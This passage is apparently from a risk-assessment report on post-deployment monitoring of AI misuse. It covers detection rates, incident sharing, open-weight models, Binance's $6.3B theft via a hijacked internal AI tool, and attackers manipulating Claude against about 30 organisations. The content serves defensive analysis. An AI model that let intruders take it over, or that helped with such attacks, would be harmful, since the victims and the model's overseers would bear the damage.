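Some of CAISI's workshop participants wanted "deviation thresholds", which are limits on how far a measurement can move before somebody has to act. A developer that expects to close 20 accounts a month for attempted malware writing might decide in advance to reconsider its estimate if it closes 40 in a month, because without a set number it could easily explain away each month's increase.

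### From an alert to a closed account

Monitoring usually begins with software, because nobody can read millions of conversations. The institute suggested scanning with cheap automated methods and having people check the results. Suppose 100 of a million conversations are serious misuse. A scan that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest produces about 1,090 alerts, 92% of them false. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take about 91 hours. A second, more expensive automated check could shorten the list, but CAISI's participants were unsure how to combine human reviewers with models acting as judges.

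Reviewers also have to guess what users intend. Rao and colleagues note that even Anthropic's tool for analysing how people use Claude can't establish this. Reading more of a user's history would help, but it would intrude on the privacy of everyone the software flags by mistake.

Once reviewers confirm misuse, the developer can restrict or close the account, strengthen a filter or, in an extreme case, return to an earlier version of the model. The institute recommended deciding beforehand who is responsible for responding, and practising the response. The slow response to OpenAI's configuration error in September shows the need for this preparation.

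The developer does not know about the 10 conversations that the scan missed. Testers can estimate the miss rate by planting their own examples of misuse and counting how many the system detects. The institute advised running such tests periodically. They are also necessary for interpreting trends. If there are 1,000 cases of misuse a year and the detection rate rises from 20% to 40%, the number of recorded cases doubles from 200 to 400, even though misuse has not increased.

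Outsiders notice things the developer can't. The institute wanted developers to set up channels for reports, pay people who find flaws, and promise not to sue or ban researchers who act in good faith. Companies that build products on a model can also provide information, since the developer may not know how those companies' customers use it. But these companies have often promised their customers privacy, which can prevent them from passing on what they see.

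Sharing incidents between developers would make it harder for someone who loses an account at one company to carry on at another. The institute suggested that developers define which events they report, use a common format, and send verified reports to incident databases and to one another. According to Rao and colleagues, this system is still immature. Each database has its own criteria, no central body collects reports, and companies have little incentive to publicise their failures. One participant did not know where to report a model's bad behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. Others said that many organisations don't check for violations of their terms of service, including the use of altered models to make child abuse images.

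### What developers lose when the weights are public

None of the account checks work on a model that people run on their own computers. The developer can't see the conversations, close an account or repair a filter. Participants in CAISI's workshops described open-weight models as "harder to monitor and impossible to retract".

After an open model is released, companies that host it for paying customers can still monitor its use, and investigators may find traces of it on a victim's network. The institute suggested that developers maintain a way for people to report misuse and work with hosting platforms to counter versions altered for harmful purposes.

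Because of this difference, recorded incidents are a poor way to compare open and closed models. If a developer finds 40 attacks in its closed model's logs, and police happen to find 2 that used an open model, the open model may still have contributed to more attacks.

### Using a model and needing it

To estimate marginal risk, an assessor needs to know how many of the attacks that used a model would have failed, or never happened, without it. Even a complete record of misuse would show only that attackers used the model.

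Suppose attackers succeed with probability *p* when they use the model and *q* when they don't. If they would have tried anyway, and the model never spoils an attack that would have worked, the share of successful attacks that depended on the model is

(*p* − *q*) / *p*.

If *p* is 10% and *q* is 8%, 20 of every 100 successful attacks that involved the model would not have succeeded without it. If *q* is 1%, that number rises to 90. The incident records could look the same in both cases. Both shares are higher if some attackers would not have tried without the model.

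Public databases can blur this distinction. The incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) includes a $4.7 million theft from Secret Network, a blockchain project. OECD's *AI-Assisted Exploit Forces Secret Network Migration to Arbitrum* (2026) justifies the label by citing a news article that linked the theft to AI's growing ability to analyse and exploit old code. A second entry, OECD's *AI-Driven Cyberattacks Cause Major Losses in Crypto Industry* (2026), also relies on an article that connects AI tools with large losses. The articles may be right, but a count of such entries partly measures how often journalists mention AI. One of CAISI's participants similarly complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage.

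For each incident, an assessor could ask:

1. What did AI do, and how do we know?
2. What could these attackers have done without it, using ordinary tools, another model or hired help?
3. Did AI make the attack faster, let the attackers reach more targets, or reduce the skill they needed?
4. Did that change affect the harm?

### The Binance theft

In October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it. The timeline comes from Binance's own incident report, which Constantin (2026) summarised in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*:

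- **June:** An engineer on the team responsible for Binance's wallets downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance noticed and replaced the computer, but the attackers had already learned who worked with the engineer.
- **September:** A fake recruiter approached a second engineer, who was looking for a new job, and eventually sent a coding test that contained malware.
- **20 October:** From that engineer's computer, and with the help of one of Binance's internal AI tools, the attackers took control of the systems of two wallet developers.
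- **29 October:** They used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that approves transfers, and emptied the first five wallets of one currency within four minutes.

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argued that only the use of the victim's own AI was new. The other steps used familiar methods such as a poisoned software package, a fake recruiter and reused credentials. "None of it required a model," Segal said in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. Cybore sells a system that detects suspicious activity in video calls, so Segal has some interest in drawing attention to fake interviews, but a less obvious interest in playing down the attackers' use of AI.

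Segal's claim is about what the attackers needed, and they may still have used AI of their own. Security experts believe that North Korean hackers use it to research targets and deceive people, according to *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (Constantin, 2026). The fake recruiter won the engineer's trust with a social media account full of personal photos and videos. *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (Landymore, 2026) suggests that these might have been AI-generated. The accounts differ on whether the later interview was by video or text, which matters because a fake face on a video call would probably have involved AI.

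The target's strong defenses are weaker evidence that the attackers used AI. The lawyer 이 (2026) inferred AI use from those defenses in *[AI & LAW] 사상 최대 8조4000억 무단 인출, AI 사용했을까*, a Korean newspaper column, but acknowledged that nobody had confirmed it. The column appeared the day before Binance published its report, which described a patient attack by mostly ordinary means. These hackers had also spent years getting better at such thefts, as Sabin (2026) described in *How North Korea perfected the crypto heist*, so their baseline without AI is high.

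If AI saved the attackers a few hours in writing the recruiter's messages, it probably made little difference. They spent five months on the operation and waited nine days between taking over the developers' systems and stealing the money.

The internal AI tool could have mattered much more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the attackers had a 90% chance of completing the theft with it and a 60% chance without it. The formula above then gives a one in three chance that the theft depended on the tool, so the expected loss due to the tool is $2.1 billion. Counting the whole $6.3 billion as AI-enabled would triple that figure, while classifying the attack as conventional would attribute none of the loss to the tool.

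An uplift trial would not have revealed this risk, because trials give the model to the attacker. Here the attackers gained access to a tool that the victim had installed, and the danger depended on the tool's permissions. The right comparison is with the same company without the tool, or with a version with fewer permissions. Threat profiles for companies that use AI agents should probably include a step in which the intruder takes over the agent.

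Segal also gave a reason companies may learn of such attacks late. To report a suspicious interview, an employee has to admit to looking for another job, possibly on a company laptop. Segal had no information that this happened at Binance, but suggested that companies promise in advance not to punish anyone who reports such an interview.

### Attacks in which a model did much of the work

Google published a case in September 2026 that is almost the reverse of Binance's. According to 이, an attacker who had broken into a cloud system used AI to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of login credentials in less than six hours. AI played a large part in this attack, but it is less clear what the attacker could have done without it, since someone who can break into a cloud system may well know how to steal credentials from it. Greater speed is the best-supported effect of using AI in this case.

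Making an attack faster can add substantial risk if it lets the attacker finish before being locked out. Suppose an attack takes six hours with AI and three days by hand, and the victim usually discovers intruders and locks them out after one day. The manual attack nearly always fails and the faster one often works, even though the attacker has learned nothing new. If the victim took a month to notice, the same time saving would add almost no risk.

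The other change to look for is in the scale of attacks. In November 2025, Anthropic said that attackers had manipulated Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had "succeeded in a small number of cases", the Miami Herald reported. Suppose they succeeded 3 times, and that without Claude they would have had time to attack only 10 targets, with the same success rate. They would then have expected one success, so Claude would have added two. Because Claude would not have made any single attack more likely to work, a trial that measured success against one target would have found no uplift.

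These cases are better evidence that attackers gained speed and scale than that they gained abilities they could not have had without AI. The bird flu case fits this pattern, since Claude's help was mostly clerical. But people who gain a new ability from a model are harder to recognise in such records, because an investigator would have to know that they lacked the skill beforehand, and a conversation may not reveal that.

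### What the companies can see, and what they want

Anthropic and OpenAI can read suspicious conversations with their own models, but they usually can't see what the same people do with other models or ordinary software. A developer might see a request to correct a piece of code and never learn whether anyone used it. Google can read suspicious conversations with Gemini, and it also investigates break-ins for clients through its security firm Mandiant, so it sometimes sees the damage as well. Victims know what damage was done but can rarely see the conversations that preceded it. Combining these records would answer more of the four questions than any one of them can, but Rao and colleagues warn that timestamps and details of activity in incident reports could help outsiders identify users.

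The companies also have an interest in the answer, though that interest varies. A company that says attackers only gained speed protects its product's reputation and weakens the case for restricting it. Saying that a model carried out most of an attack can advertise the model's abilities or support regulation the company favours. In either case, reporting that it closed accounts makes the company's monitoring look good. Victims have interests too. Binance called the fake recruiter's methods "more advanced and deceptive" than earlier ones, which makes being fooled by them easier to excuse.

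A company's statement that its model "significantly accelerated" an attack is hard to check without the evidence behind it. Outsiders can ask which tasks the model did, how long they took, how often its output was wrong, and how long a person with standard tools would need for the same work. A security team can estimate the last figure without the attacker's cooperation by repeating the tasks on a practice network with and without the model.

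### Correcting the forecast

The U.S. AI Safety Institute wanted developers to document how earlier risk predictions compared with the actual impact of their comparison models, where that information is available. Developers can do this only if the predictions were about something observable. For example, they can check a prediction that fewer than 200 people a year will get past the safeguards, but not a prediction that a model will pose "limited" risk.

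The earlier example of a developer with a limit of 0.2 added attacks a year shows how a correction might work. In tests, the safeguards let through 60 of 1,000 people who would try to misuse the model. The developer allowed for 180 after release, three times as many, which kept the expected risk just under the limit.

Now suppose that monitors confirm 36 such people in the first three months, and that planted examples suggest they catch 60% of them. The true number is then about 36 / 0.6 = 60 in three months, or 240 a year. The expected risk becomes

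240 / 1,000 × 1.095 = 0.26 attacks a year,

which is over the limit. Chance alone could put the annual number anywhere from about 170 to 330, so the original allowance might still be right, but the developer has good reason to strengthen the safeguards while it collects more data.

The developer also needs to find out which part of the forecast was wrong. If 1,000 people tried, the safeguards let through 24% of them instead of the 6% in the tests, and the developer should allow for a factor of four, not three, when it tests the next model. If 4,000 people tried, the safeguards worked as well as they had in the tests, and the mistake was in predicting how many people would try, which a better red team would not have prevented. The developer can tell which happened by counting blocked attempts as well as successful ones, provided that it recognises when one person is using several accounts.

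Epidemics and other disasters are so rare that waiting to see whether they happen gives the developer almost no feedback on its estimate. It can still check the earlier parts of the estimate, such as how many people ask for help with a weapon, how many get past the filters, and how often the advice they receive would work. If those figures are several times higher than predicted, the developer should raise its estimate without waiting for an attack.
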